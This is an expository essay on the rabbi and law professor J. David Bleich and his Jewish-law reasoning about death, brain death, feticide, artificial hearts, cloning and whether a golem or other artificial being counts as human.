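# J. David Bleich on Human Life, Personhood and the Moral Status of Machines

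## Bleich's work and how Jewish law protects life

J. David Bleich (born 1936) is an American Orthodox rabbi and law professor who has spent six decades applying Jewish law to questions raised by medicine and technology, including organ transplants, abortion, in vitro fertilization and, lately, self-driving cars. Jewish law, or halakhah, is the body of rules that rabbis derive by argument from the Talmud, the medieval codes and later rulings, and observant Jews treat it as binding. Bleich's work on patients and embryos has required him to determine what makes something a living human being under that law. In a 1998 article on cloning, he also discussed the golem, an artificial humanlike creature that mystics in Jewish tradition make from dust.

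According to Yeshiva University's *Faculty Directory*, Bleich teaches Talmud at the Rabbi Isaac Elchanan Theological Seminary, the university's affiliated rabbinical school in New York, and heads its postgraduate institute for Talmudic jurisprudence and family law. He also holds a chair in Jewish law and ethics at Cardozo Law School, where he has taught bioethics. His writing reflects both posts, discussing rabbinic rulings alongside American constitutional cases, and he cites both neurology journals and medieval commentators in his endnotes.

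Much of his English work first appeared in *Tradition*, the journal of the Rabbinical Council of America, where he writes a regular survey of recent halakhic literature. In *Jewish Law*, a spring 2026 review in the magazine *Jewish Action*, Sochaczewski counts more than 150 installments since 1967. Bleich has revised many of them for *Contemporary Halakhic Problems*, which has run to eight volumes since 1977. A second series, *Bioethical Dilemmas*, has two volumes. The prose is dense, and Sochaczewski wonders whether some readers can get through it.

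The main risk in reading Bleich's surveys is mistaking other people's rulings for his own views. He may set out a view at length and with some sympathy without holding it. In *The Methodology of Halakhah*, his introduction to the first volume, he warns that he is analyzing halakhic reasoning and not attempting definitive rulings. He repeats the warning in later volumes, including in *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Vol IV, Preface*.

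Bleich (1989), in *Of Cerebral, Respiratory and Cardiac Death*, rejects brain death outright as a standard for Jewish law. In the body of the article, he finds "a measure of cogency" in the argument that total destruction of the brain amounts to decapitation. He largely takes back this concession in an endnote, where he says the argument is not conclusive "in this writer's opinion" and offers a different theory.

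### How halakhah reaches a ruling

Sochaczewski thinks Bleich gives the fullest account of his method in *Contemporary Halakhic Problems, Volume VIII* (2024). Bleich starts from the premise that God revealed the law at Sinai, in the written Torah and in an oral tradition that explains it, and that this revelation is over. Human beings must now interpret the law by reasoning from texts, and not even a prophet can settle a legal question by revelation. Bleich illustrates this with the Talmudic story of Rabbi Eliezer, who worked miracles and summoned a heavenly voice to support his position on a point of ritual law. His colleagues still held to the majority view.

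Some texts carry more authority than others. Nobody may overturn a clear and undisputed ruling of the Talmud, which consists of the Mishnah and the Gemara. The Mishnah is the digest of oral law that Rabbi Judah the Prince compiled around 200 CE, and the Gemara is the discussion of it that scholars completed around 500. Scholars since about 1500 have also been reluctant to contradict their medieval predecessors, but Bleich calls this a convention and notes that Elijah of Vilna, the eighteenth-century Talmudist, sometimes broke it. Rabbis today rely heavily on the Shulhan Arukh, a sixteenth-century code, and on responsa, the written answers that individual rabbis give to legal questions.

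Competent scholars reading the same texts often disagree. Bleich thinks God deliberately left the Torah ambiguous so that two qualified people can honestly reach opposite conclusions and both conclusions count as Torah. People still need one answer to follow in practice. In *Lomdut and Psak*, the introduction to his fifth volume, Bleich mentions some of the rules for choosing it: following the majority, preferring the later authority, and applying set rules to doubtful cases. Doubts about biblical law are resolved strictly and doubts about rabbinic law leniently.

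Bleich holds that rabbis may not base halakhic decisions on policy considerations, because nobody can be sure of God's reasons unless the tradition states them. An American judge, by contrast, can ask what a statute is for and read it accordingly. When the outcome under Jewish law is harsh or pointless, rabbis have narrow powers to legislate, and otherwise people can change the facts so that the rule doesn't apply. For instance, firstborn male livestock must be offered at a Temple that no longer stands, so the owner sells the pregnant animal to a non-Jew, whose animals are exempt. By this method, one could not argue that some new kind of being should count as human because society would be kinder or safer for it.

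Bleich sorts rulings into three kinds. In a *substantive* ruling, the rabbi deduces the answer from the primary sources. In an *adjudicative* ruling, the rabbi chooses among earlier authorities' opinions. Most rulings today are adjudicative. In a *prophylactic* ruling, which Bleich also calls "halakhic punting," the rabbi finds a way to avoid deciding.

Much of the work of making a substantive ruling is noticing which legal category applies. Bleich tells of a family meal at which the bread tasted odd to him. Dough counts as bread only if water makes up most of the liquid in it. The hostess knew this rule and had used more water than fruit juice, but she had not counted the sugar. Halakhah classes granulated sugar, which is dried cane sap, with fruit juice, and the sugar and juice together outweighed the water.

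In a longer example, Chaim Soloveitchik of Brisk, a founder of the analytic style of Talmud study, put a puzzle to a rabbi who doubted the value of that style. Some meat from a non-Jewish woman's pot falls into a Jewish woman's pot, and nobody knows whether there is sixty times as much kosher food as non-kosher meat.

1. Meat mixed with meat is a single kind of food. Biblical law then asks only for a kosher majority, and the sixty-to-one ratio is a rabbinic addition, so the doubt goes leniently.
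2. But nobody salted the non-kosher meat, so it still holds blood. Blood is a different kind of food, for which the ratio is biblical. The ruling turns strict.
3. The blood has already cooked, however, and most early authorities treat the ban on cooked blood as merely rabbinic. Lenient.
4. The animal was carrion, and cooking does not lift the biblical ban on carrion. Strict.
5. Tosafot, the medieval glosses on the Talmud, exclude blood from the ban on carrion. Lenient again.

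In one version, Soloveitchik adds a case in which a Jewish butcher slaughters the animal properly and then finds a fatal defect in it. Its blood is then *yozei*, something that came out of a forbidden being and takes on that being's legal status, so the ruling is strict after all. Until he adds this case, the only thing that changes about the pots is how he classifies their contents.

Bleich uses such cases to explain why a computer could not do the rabbi's job. If ruling were only a matter of applying principles to facts, he writes in the eighth volume, a properly programmed machine would be enough and "Rabbi Google" might be the recognized authority, though on the next page he calls the scholar's own brain a "computer" loaded with the sources. In *Lomdut and Psak* he adds that command of the sources is not enough, since weighing arguments is partly an art, just as no amount of instruction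 will make a musician of someone without talent. This objection applies much more clearly to a machine that retrieves rules than to one that can weigh arguments. These remarks concern skill at deciding cases, not whether a machine could be alive or human.

Other Orthodox writers dispute parts of this account. Bleich describes qualified scholars as infallible in a limited sense, because God licensed their interpretation. Sochaczewski objects that the Torah prescribes a sacrifice for when the high court rules wrongly and the people sin as a result. Bleich also gives very little legal weight to medieval works that came to light only in modern times, such as those of Menachem Meiri. Sochaczewski thinks he should have acknowledged the authorities who do give them weight. On a subject with few sources, one additional text might change the conclusion.

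### Why medical facts cannot define death

A physician can report that a patient's heart is beating, that certain reflexes are absent and that no treatment will help. But Bleich holds that whether a body in that state is a living person or a corpse is "an ethical, religious and legal question, not a medical one."

His reason is that calling someone dead has consequences as well as describing a body. The undertaker is called, mourning begins, the heirs inherit and the spouse may remarry. A legal system could attach those consequences to various physical events. Common law attached them to the end of circulation and breathing. Many European jurisdictions once required a seventy-two-hour wait before burial, which in effect made decay part of the test. By 1989 most American states used the absence of brain activity. People who disagree about what counts as death can still agree about every measurement,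 and Bleich thinks they mostly do.

For Bleich, the law defines death and doctors determine whether a patient meets the definition, which is why he discusses clinical studies at length in the same article. He thinks the Talmud fixed the definition, so those who accept halakhah cannot choose another. Someone who believes that death is a biological event, and that the law should simply track it, will reject his starting point. Bleich offers that person little beyond the observation that societies have drawn the line in different places.

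### Alive, human, and the victim of a homicide

Under halakhah, saving a life takes precedence over every prohibition in the Torah except those on idolatry, adultery and murder, according to *Quality and Sanctity of Life, a Torah View*, an essay on the responsa of the American authority Moshe Feinstein. Bleich holds that each moment of life has infinite value, whatever its quality. Whether a being has this protection depends on three questions, which rabbis answer from different sources.

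Jewish law's protection of a being's life involves three questions: whether it is alive, whether it is human, and whether killing it is homicide. Bleich recognizes a single sign of life, vital motion, by which he means integrated movement of any organ or limb, above all the heartbeat. Life alone does not bring a being under the law of homicide, since slaughtering a cow is not murder. Being human in halakhah means belonging to a legal category, and disputes over it are largely about birth and descent. Even if a being is alive and human, killing it is not automatically homicide.

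Halakhah forbids many acts against living things without classing them as homicide, and cruelty to animals is the clearest example. Abortion is a harder case. Under the Noahide Code, the seven commandments that halakhah holds binding on all humanity, killing a fetus is a capital crime. Most authorities conclude that the Torah must also forbid it to Jews in at least some situations, but they disagree about why. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Abortion* lists homicide as only one of several possible grounds, and grants that a Jew who kills a fetus does not bear the punishment for homicide.

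Jewish law also treats some killings as homicide even though a court does not sentence the killer. PaleoJudaica's *the talmud and penalty for murder* (2017) quotes a columnist's summary of the Talmudic rule, under which only direct, premeditated and immediate killing carries the death penalty. Someone who causes a death indirectly is not executed. The Talmud also exempts the killer of a *terefah*, a person who already has a fatal organic injury, though both kinds of killing are still forbidden.

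When a rabbi writes that someone who destroys an unusual being is "exempt," it does not follow that the act is allowed or that the being is not human, and each of those conclusions needs its own argument.

### The contrast with accounts based on mental capacities

Philosophers more often ask about moral status, the standing that makes a being's treatment matter for its own sake, and many of them base it on a mental capacity. Peter Singer, in *Animal Liberation* (1975), argues that any being with sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, has interests that count, and that a being without it has none. Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), holds that rational beings, which can act on principles they can recognize as reasons, are ends in themselves, while things without reason have value only as means. Michael Tooley, in "Abortion and Infanticide" (1972),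 argues that a being has a serious right to life only if it is self-aware, meaning that it grasps itself as one subject that continues through time. He accepts that newborn babies therefore have no such right.

Bleich's tests contain none of these. In the 1989 article he considers a proposal to treat the permanent loss of breathing as death only when the patient is also unconscious, and answers that there is not "the slightest hint" in rabbinic literature that consciousness is a sign of life. His claim is about what shows that a human body is alive, and it would be a stretch to read a whole theory of moral status into it. Still, the results differ sharply from the philosophers'. A newborn and a permanently unconscious adult have the same protection from killing as anyone else. The law of homicide does not cover chimpanzees, though they can certainly suffer and may have some sense of themselves.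 Mental capacity does count elsewhere in halakhah, for example in deciding who can make a contract or give a divorce, but killing someone who lacks the competence to do either is still murder.

Singer would object that favoring beings merely because they are human is a prejudice, which he calls speciesism and compares to racism. Bleich does not try to answer that kind of challenge from premises a secular critic would share. In *Abortion in Halakhic Literature* he writes that a Jewish response "cannot simply echo humanistic principles and values" and has to come from halakhah itself. A reader who does not accept the authority of halakhah therefore gets a clear account of which beings it protects, but no independent reason to agree. The capacity theories also face a difficulty, since each has to explain what protects human beings who lack the capacity it favors, and most people reject Tooley's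 answer about newborns.

The two approaches also require different evidence. Singer would need little more than proof that an unfamiliar being feels pain to grant it moral standing. Bleich would still have to ask whether it shows vital motion and whether it counts as human under halakhah.

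## When a protected life begins and ends

### The fetus

The Noahide Code's death penalty for killing a fetus comes from Genesis 9:6, usually translated "Whoever sheds the blood of man, by man shall his blood be shed." The Hebrew can also be divided so that the verse concerns someone who sheds the blood of "man within man." Rabbi Ishmael reads it this way in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 57b) and explains that the phrase means a fetus in its mother's womb. Zevi Ashkenazi, an eighteenth-century authority, used the same verse in discussing the golem.

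Jews are exempt from that penalty because Exodus 21:12 prescribes death for striking "a man" so that he dies, and the rabbis took this wording to exclude an unborn child. According to the Mishnah (Oholot 7:6), when labor endangers the mother, those attending her may dismember the fetus, because her life has priority. Once the child is born, they may not, because one life may not be set aside for another. In *Abortion in Halakhic Literature*, Bleich infers that killing the fetus is wrong without a threat to the mother. Tosafot reach the same conclusion from the principle that nothing forbidden to non-Jews is permitted to Jews.

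The authorities Bleich surveys disagree about what kind of wrong feticide is. Elijah Mizrachi held that feticide and murder are the same in principle. A Jewish court can execute only a killer who received a formal warning, and nobody can give a definite warning about a fetus, since some fetuses would never have developed fully. Non-Jews need no such warning, so they face the full penalty.

Joseph Trani, a seventeenth-century rabbi in Constantinople, denied that feticide is homicide. He cited a Talmudic rule that a court that has condemned a pregnant woman to death does not wait for her to give birth, and has the fetus killed first to spare her body an indignity. Trani argued that no court would commit murder to protect the dignity of a corpse, so he classed feticide as unlawful wounding. Yair Bacharach classed it with the wasting of male seed. Yechiel Weinberg, a twentieth-century authority,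 objected that Bacharach's prohibition applies only to a person's own offspring, so a woman could perform an abortion on anyone except herself.

In a survey on stem cells, Bleich (2002) reduces the dispute over feticide to two positions. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, considers feticide by a Jew a non-capital form of homicide and permits abortion only when the fetus threatens the mother's life. Others consider it a lesser offense and accept somewhat weaker reasons for abortion.

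The classification of feticide mattered in a case from the First World War. A German officer ordered a Jewish doctor at gunpoint to perform an abortion on a woman he had made pregnant. A Jew must die rather than commit murder but may break most other laws to stay alive. If feticide is a kind of murder, it seems the doctor had to let the officer shoot him. Isser Yehudah Unterman, later a chief rabbi of Israel, argued that the doctor could comply even if feticide is a kind of murder, because the Torah does not list it as a separate prohibition. Joseph Babad had already argued that the duty to die rests on the equal value of every life, and that the law values a fetus less than a person who has been born.

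The status of an embryo in its first forty days is even less clear. The Talmud quotes Rav Hisda as calling it "mere water" in a ruling on whether a priest's widowed daughter may eat food reserved for priestly families. Bleich does not conclude from this that destroying such an embryo is allowed. If Bacharach is right about the reason for the ban, the embryo's age makes no difference. An early code, *Halakhot Gedolot*, permits people to break the Sabbath to save an embryo at this stage.

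In vitro fertilization adds another problem, because an embryo in a laboratory is not "within" anyone. Bleich (1991) discusses the parentage of children conceived this way, and Bleich (2016), in *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*, discusses the disposal of fertilized eggs. *Displaced Persons Part II*, a Bais HaVaad article on unimplanted embryos, cites Bleich (1991) and refers to several rabbis who have debated whether one may break the Sabbath to save an embryo outside the womb.

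### How Bleich derives vital motion

Bleich's account of death starts from a passage about someone buried under a collapsed building on the Sabbath, when digging is normally forbidden (Yoma 85a). Rescuers must dig if there is any chance that the victim is alive, and must stop once they are certain that the victim is dead. The rabbis disagree about how much of the body to uncover. One opinion is that rescuers must reach the nose and check for breath, and another is that checking the heart is enough. Rav Papa adds that the two sides differ only when the rescuers start from the feet. If they start from the head and find no breath, everyone agrees that they may stop.

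Bleich argues that a victim whose heart still beats is alive, although the later codes require checking the nose and so seem to define death as the end of breathing. He relies on two comments by Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator. Rashi writes that the passage concerns a victim who resembles a corpse "in that he does not move his limbs." Bleich infers that a victim who moves is alive, whatever the other signs. The Hebrew word for "limb" also covers internal organs, so a beating heart counts as movement. Rashi also writes that life can sometimes be detected at the nose when it cannot be detected at the heart. Bleich takes this as a point about diagnosis, since a rescuer without a stethoscope could easily miss a weak heartbeat, especially in an obese victim.

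Bleich admits that the Yoma passage itself does not make stillness a condition of death. He suggests that Rashi found the condition in another part of the Mishnah (Oholot 1:6), where a decapitated animal has the ritual impurity of a carcass even if it still twitches, as a lizard's severed tail does. If the end of breathing were enough for death, there would be no need to mention the twitching, since a headless animal obviously cannot breathe. Bleich concludes that the rabbis assumed that movement normally shows life and made an exception for *pirkus*, convulsive movement of the kind seen after decapitation.

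He then combines the two passages to argue that breathing and heartbeat are examples of vital motion rather than separate signs of life, and that death is the end of all such motion. Decapitation kills because the loss of blood makes any remaining movement merely spasmodic. To explain what makes movement vital, Bleich cites Maimonides, who describes a force that spreads through the limbs "from a single root and source."

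The weakest step is from the animals back to Rashi. Bedzow, Stadlan and Loike (2020), in *Is "Vital Motion" a Halakhic Concept?*, think Rashi was only describing the scene, in which the victim is lying still and the rescuers therefore need to check. Bleich himself mentions in an endnote that one medieval authority, known as Rosh, thought that for Rashi the Mishnah's definition applied only to animals. If Rosh was right, it is hard to see how Rashi could have applied that definition to the man under the rubble.

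### Breathing, consciousness and the brain

Bleich has other evidence against a test of breathing alone. According to the Mishnah (Gittin 70b), a man whose windpipe and gullet have been cut can still order a divorce for his wife, so the law treats him as alive even though he cannot breathe normally and will soon die. Bleich also gives the example of a polio patient in an iron lung, a machine that breathes for people whose muscles no longer can. Such a patient can be awake and talking, but would count as dead if death were the loss of the ability to breathe.

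Defenders of the breathing test could add that a patient must also be unconscious to count as dead. Bleich denies that rabbinic literature ever treats consciousness as a sign of life. He also objects that the revised test would count an unconscious patient as dead despite a beating heart and measurable brain activity. He accepts, however, that anyone who meets the halakhic criteria for death is certainly unconscious. This argument concerns when a human being dies and does not address who is human.

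Brain death is the irreversible loss of all brain function while a ventilator supplies oxygen and the heart still beats. Some who accept it as death compare it to decapitation, which requires treating a brain that has permanently stopped working as though it were gone. Bleich replies that halakhah distinguishes a failed organ from a missing one. An animal whose liver has been removed is not kosher, but an animal whose liver does not work may be. Similarly, the marriage restrictions on a man whose testes have been removed do not apply to a man whose testes are present but do not function. These examples from dietary and marriage law show that the distinction exists, but they don't prove that it must also govern death.

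He also disputes that the brain is destroyed in these patients. Autopsies had found the brain only partly liquefied, and in some patients the brain still controlled hormonal activity. As of 1989, the longest recorded survival after a diagnosis of brain death was 63 days, in a pregnant woman whose baby was delivered by Caesarean section.

Later findings strengthened this part of his case. Bedzow, Loike and Stadlan (2020), in *We Shouldn't Wait for Heaven*, note that brain-dead patients have healed wounds and fought infections, and that one brain-dead child matured sexually. In 2008 the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, kept the brain-death standard but stopped justifying it by the body's loss of integrated functioning. It instead defined death as the loss of what is essential to a human being. This change fits Bleich's claim that the definition of death is not a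 medical finding, although the council reached the opposite conclusion about brain death.

### The Chief Rabbinate's ruling

In November 1986, Israel's Chief Rabbinate Council approved heart transplants at Hadassah Hospital in Jerusalem under certain conditions. News reports said the council had accepted brain death, but Bleich points out that the ruling does not use the term. The council held that death is the end of independent breathing, and that destruction of the brain shows that breathing has ended for good. Avraham Steinberg, a physician who wrote a background paper for the council, gave the same account. He thought tests of blood flow to the brain were unnecessary, because other tests could show that the patient would never breathe again.

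Moshe Tendler, an American rabbi and biologist, defended brain death more directly. Stadlan (2014), in *Is the Concept of Vital Motion a Halakhic Definition of Death?*, describes Tendler's view as "physiological decapitation", meaning that the patient is dead because the brain is in effect cut off from the body. Bleich's argument about failed organs is therefore aimed at Tendler's theory, and the iron-lung case at the council's.

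Saul Israeli, a member of the council, tried to answer the objection from Rashi by explaining that the council had relied on the end of breathing only because such patients also show no muscular movement. Bleich replies that doctors have seen brain-dead patients move, and that a polio patient with total paralysis would still count as dead under Israeli's rule. He also asks why the movement of an arm should count when the movement of the heart does not.

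Both sides claim the support of Moshe Feinstein, perhaps the most influential American halakhic authority of the twentieth century. The council said that Feinstein came to accept neurological criteria late in life, which Bleich calls false. Feinstein described removing a donor's heart as homicide, and repeated this in a volume published some eight months before his death. He did require blood-flow tests for some accident victims, but Bleich reads this as an extra precaution before declaring someone dead. Bedzow and colleagues nevertheless list Feinstein among those who accept the irreversible end of breathing as death and allow doctors to establish it by neurological tests.

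### Artificial hearts

In a 1986 installment of his *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature*, Bleich discusses whether replacing a heart kills the patient, as it might seem to if a heartbeat is the main sign of life. He was writing after Barney Clark had lived for 112 days with a mechanical heart. If Clark died when surgeons removed his own heart, his wife was free to remarry and his family had to bury him while he was still talking to them. Bleich thinks this is obviously absurd but wants a halakhic reason for rejecting it.

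Bleich draws on an eighteenth-century dispute about whether a chicken was kosher. A woman cleaning the bird could not find a heart and consulted Zevi Ashkenazi. He ruled that it was kosher, reasoning that no creature can live without a heart, so the chicken must have had one, and a cat had probably taken it. Jonathan Eybeschutz replied that some other piece of tissue might have performed the heart's function. Bleich argues that Ashkenazi could accept this possibility while still thinking it unlikely in the chicken's case. On this view, life requires the heart's function, which a machine can supply.

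Bleich writes that the heart "is not the hallmark of personhood." He looks instead for integrated movement of the organism, whether a natural or an artificial organ produces it. Throughout, he is discussing a device inside a human body.

For Bleich, a stopped heart is not death either if doctors can restart it. Otherwise every patient who had open-heart surgery would have died and come back to life. Rabbis have debated what would follow from a real resurrection. In one Talmudic story, Rabbah gets drunk at a Purim feast, cuts Rabbi Zeira's throat and revives him the next day through prayer. Chaim Joseph David Azulai, another eighteenth-century authority, asked whether Zeira had to marry his wife again, and concluded that he did not, because revival cancels the death. Bleich does not need to settle this question, since he holds that a heart patient whose circulation surgeons restore was alive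 all along.

### Objections to vital motion

Stadlan, a neurosurgeon, objects that Bleich has never said how to detect vital motion without relying on circulation. Suppose a patient's heart stops and will not restart. Chest compressions or a pump could still move blood around the body, and Bleich holds that an artificial source of movement is as good as a natural one. It is then unclear when a doctor may stop and declare death. David Shabtai, a student of Bleich's, answers that the test is the person's natural ability to circulate blood. Stadlan replies that this contradicts what Bleich wrote about artificial hearts.

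Stadlan also uses an experiment with a pregnant sheep. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading Jerusalem authority, had Steinberg test whether a decapitated ewe could carry a lamb to birth, and the ewe did. Its organs kept working together, yet under the Mishnah a decapitated animal is dead. Bleich could answer that decapitation kills only when the blood drains away, which is close to what he wrote in 1989, but he would then apparently have to call the headless ewe alive.

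Stadlan adds that vital motion is a recent idea, since Bleich's 1973 article on death mentions only heartbeat and breathing as halakhic criteria. In his notes, Bleich traces the theory to Hebrew articles beginning in the winter of 1976–77. A late date weakens any claim that vital motion was always the recognized definition, though it would not make the interpretation wrong.

Bleich had written that in a person who has not been decapitated, bodily movement is an absolute sign of life. Bedzow and colleagues dispute the textual basis for his position. They cite a Talmudic passage (Hullin 21a) about a person torn open along the back "like a fish," who already has the impurity of a corpse. Rashi comments that this applies even if the person is still moving, and he uses the word *pirkus* although the body is in one piece. Maimonides rules similarly about someone whose backbone is broken along with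 most of the surrounding flesh.

They also find passages in which *pirkus* occurs in living creatures. A chicken that convulses after being trampled may still be slaughtered for food if it survives for twenty-four hours, so it was alive while convulsing. They conclude that *pirkus* is an ordinary word for convulsions, and that what the movement means depends on whether the person or animal will go on living.

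The passage about the torn body is the stronger evidence because it seems to refute Bleich's statement about people who have not been decapitated. He could use Maimonides's description to argue that such a body no longer moves from a single source, but he would then need a way to recognize a single source, which is what Stadlan asks for. The passages about living animals show that the word has no fixed technical meaning, but the rabbis could still have distinguished vital movement from other movement. Bedzow and colleagues say they are arguing only that the idea of vital motion needs a different source, not dismissing heartbeat as a sign of life.

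### Killing the dying and the fatally injured

Bleich considers taking the heart of a brain-dead donor to be killing, even though the donor will soon die and the recipient might live for years. Because he gives every moment of life infinite value, he holds that saving one life or several cannot outweigh a donor's last hours. He applies the same rule to smaller acts, including withdrawing life support, and even objects to some tests for brain death because moving a dying patient might hasten death. But he allows a patient to accept an organ that someone else has wrongly removed.

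The penalty for killing a dying person depends on why that person was dying. Someone who kills a patient dying of natural illness is liable to execution. Bleich explains that the killer has taken all the life the victim had left, just as the killer of an eighty-year-old has. The Talmud (Sanhedrin 78a) contrasts this with ten men who beat someone to death with ten sticks. Most of the sages exempt all ten from execution, since none of them took the whole life. Rabbi Judah ben Batyra holds the last one liable if they struck in turn, because he hastened the death.

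The *terefah* is a separate category. A person becomes a *terefah* by losing certain organs or having them perforated, whether the cause is an attacker, a disease or a surgeon, and even if death is not imminent. Killing a *terefah* is homicide, but the killer is not executed.

In 1986 Bleich thought that someone with an artificial heart had to be considered a *terefah*. The Talmud's list of fatal defects is permanent for animals, but Maimonides makes a human being's status depend on whether doctors judge the injury incurable and fatal. Bleich therefore expected that if artificial hearts improved enough, their recipients might no longer be considered *terefah*, and anyone who killed one of them would then face the death penalty.

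## Descent, the clone and the golem as tests of who is human

Horses also have a heartbeat, so a rabbi cannot use vital motion to determine which living things are human. Bleich (1998) takes up the question of who is human in *Cloning*, two years after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Scientists in Scotland had put the nucleus of an adult sheep's udder cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then jolted the egg with electricity so that it behaved as if newly fertilized. They needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb.

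Bleich wrote his article after the cloning of a sheep, when nobody had yet cloned a human being, and asked what status a human clone would have. The only asexual reproduction that rabbis had discussed was the making of a golem, a man formed from dust, so the article surveys opinions on golems at length.

### The descent rule

Chaim Soloveitchik reportedly once asked why a horse is a horse, and answered that it is because its mother was a horse, not because it has the features a horse must have. Under the Mishnah (Bekhorot 5b), descent also determines whether an animal is kosher. The offspring of a kosher animal is kosher even if it looks like a non-kosher one, and the offspring of a non-kosher animal is non-kosher even if it looks like a kosher one.

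Bleich writes that reason or some other trait may have set the first humans apart at Creation, but that their descendants are human even if they lack it. He also cites Elchanan Wasserman, a twentieth-century Talmudist, who held that *yozei* applies beyond food and that whatever comes out of a being has that being's status.

Rulings on unusual births support the rule. Azriel Rosenfeld, a rabbi and computer scientist, collected several of them in *Religion and the Robot* (1966). In one, a man told a rabbi that his wife had given birth to a boy with eyes high on his forehead and a crooked mouth directly beneath them. The rabbi suggested to Eleazar Fleckeles of Prague that they might let the child die because, according to the Mishnah, anything lacking human form "is not a child." Fleckeles answered that the passage concerns only the mother's ritual impurity, and that causing the boy's death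 would be murder. In the seventeenth century Jacob Hagiz doubted whether killing a person without understanding is a capital crime, but the *Mishnah Berurah*, a later commentary on the Shulhan Arukh, rejects his doubt.

### Clones

Bleich concludes that a human clone carried by a woman is human because it grows from human tissue. He thinks a clone that develops entirely in a laboratory incubator is also human, although its killer might not face the usual punishment for homicide.

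Species is harder to determine when a clone's birth mother and genetic donor belong to different species, as when a cow gives birth to an animal cloned from a pig's cell. Bleich holds that giving birth makes the cow its mother, and species follows the mother. But authorities disagree about whether the father's species also counts, and the Shulhan Arukh treats the offspring of a stag and a ewe as possibly part deer. Bleich interprets "father" to include any animal, male or female, that supplies genetic material, so the cow's offspring is part pig if the father's species counts.

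By the same reasoning, a chimpanzee clone born to a woman would be human in Jewish law, even with a chimpanzee's genes and body. Bleich cites a Talmudic discussion (Niddah 23b) of animal-like creatures born to human mothers. A human clone carried by an ape would be only doubtfully human. He concedes that some of this may be counterintuitive. He doesn't say whether the chimpanzee clone would also be part chimpanzee, as his treatment of the pig suggests.

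Bleich still opposes cloning people in nearly all cases because the cloned child might suffer physical defects or psychological harm. He would consider allowing it to save a sick sibling who needed bone marrow.

### Rava's artificial man

The golem literature starts from a few lines in the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b). Rava says that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and that only sin prevents them. He made a man and sent him to Rabbi Zeira, who spoke to the man and got no reply. Zeira said that the man must have come from one of the sages and told him to return to his dust. Sefaria's *The Golem* also includes the next lines, in which two other rabbis study *Sefer Yetzirah*, a mystical work on creation, every Friday, produce a calf and eat it.

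Bleich argues that Zeira must have known the man was artificial before speaking to him, since silence alone would not distinguish a golem from a mute person. In his view, Zeira destroyed the man for being defective and would presumably have spared one who could talk. He relies on Maharsha, a seventeenth-century Polish commentator, who called speech the power of the soul and said that Rava could not create a soul.

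### Whether destroying a golem is homicide

Zevi Ashkenazi, known as Hakham Zevi, had an ancestor, Elijah of Chelm, who people said had made a golem. In *Chakham Tzvi 93*, Ashkenazi asks whether a golem could count toward a minyan. The Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, so perhaps what a righteous person makes is likewise that person's offspring, and therefore Jewish. But Zeira destroyed the man Rava had made. Ashkenazi thinks Zeira would not have done so if the man could have been useful in a minyan, and concludes that a golem does not count.

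He still has to explain why Zeira was not guilty of murder, so he reads Genesis 9:6, the feticide verse, as covering only a human being who formed inside another. Rava's man did not form in a womb, so destroying him was not bloodshed.

Gershon Leiner, a nineteenth-century Hasidic leader, objected that Adam did not form in a womb either. On Ashkenazi's reading, anyone could have murdered Adam with impunity, which Leiner thought absurd. Bleich adds two replies of his own:

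1. The rabbis' interpretation widens the ban. It forbids shedding the blood of *even* a man within a man, which brings in the fetus without requiring that every victim should once have been one.
2. The verse belongs to the Noahide Code, and the ban on murder that binds Jews comes from other verses. If Genesis 9:6 does contain a limit, the limit applies only under the Noahide Code.

If the second reply is right, the verse cannot explain why Zeira, a Jew, was allowed to destroy the man. Both replies remove one reason for thinking that a being formed outside a womb lacks the protection of the law of homicide, but neither shows that a golem is human. Bleich does not drop Ashkenazi's argument completely, since it seems to be why he hesitates to punish someone who kills a clone grown in an incubator.

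Ashkenazi's responsum now comes up often in discussions of artificial intelligence, sometimes with a stronger conclusion than he drew. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) quotes his biographer, Yosie Levine, who takes the ruling to mean that no artificial life form is human unless it comes from a human womb. But Ashkenazi mentions the womb only to explain why Zeira had not shed blood. Bleich finds it unclear whether Ashkenazi thought the golem was human. He notes that Chaim Eleazar Shapira, who asked whether a golem could slaughter animals for food, believed Ashkenazi did.

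### Four views of the golem

Bleich finds four positions in the literature:

- Abraham Azulai, an early seventeenth-century authority, held that a golem has the status of an animal. So did Ashkenazi's son Jacob Emden, who compared Rava's man to a dog trained to run errands. Bleich lists Ashkenazi as a possible supporter.
- Zadok ha-Kohen of Lublin held that a golem is fully human, and reported that the whole argument had come to him in a dream. Golems keep growing, so Zeira may have destroyed this one because it was becoming dangerous, and its destruction would then prove nothing about its status. Zadok thought that a golem has an adult's reason from the start, although it has no soul and cannot speak.
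- Maharsha and Leiner held that a golem is human only if it can speak. Leiner distinguished Rava's man from a mute person, who has the power of speech but a mouth that cannot use it. In a passage that Rosenfeld translates in *Human Identity* (1977), Leiner adds that if the righteous did create a complete man, he could join a minyan like anyone else.
- Joseph Rosen, whose responsa carry the title *Zofnat Pa'aneah*, held that a golem does not have the standing of a living creature at all. Bleich remarks that, taken literally, this would let someone cut a golem's hair on the Sabbath, when cutting a person's hair is forbidden.

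*Golem Mythical Creature or Historical Fact*, an article on the Chabad website, reports a consensus that man-made men are not full humans. Bleich's survey does not support this. Zadok plainly disagrees, and on Bleich's reading Maharsha and Leiner would count a golem as human if it could speak.

Bleich does not choose among the four, and for his purpose he does not have to. He thinks Maharsha, Leiner and Zadok would certainly accept a clone as human. To persuade the authorities who reject the golem and might also reject a clone, he uses the descent rule, since a clone has a human progenitor and a golem has none.

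### Reason and parentage in the endnotes

The authorities who denied that golems are human do not discuss a golem that could reason. In note 66, Bleich writes that it is "possible, but not demonstrable" that they would accept such a golem as human.

Rosenfeld had been much more confident, writing that virtually all the authorities agree an intelligent golem would be human. His evidence is that several of them looked for further reasons to exclude Rava's man from a minyan, and most mentioned his lack of intelligence while none mentioned his lack of human parents. This is suggestive, but it is an argument from silence about a case they were not considering. Judah Asad, a nineteenth-century authority whom Bleich cites, excluded the golem because it has an animating spirit but no soul. Evidence of reasoning might not have changed his mind, so Bleich's caution seems right.

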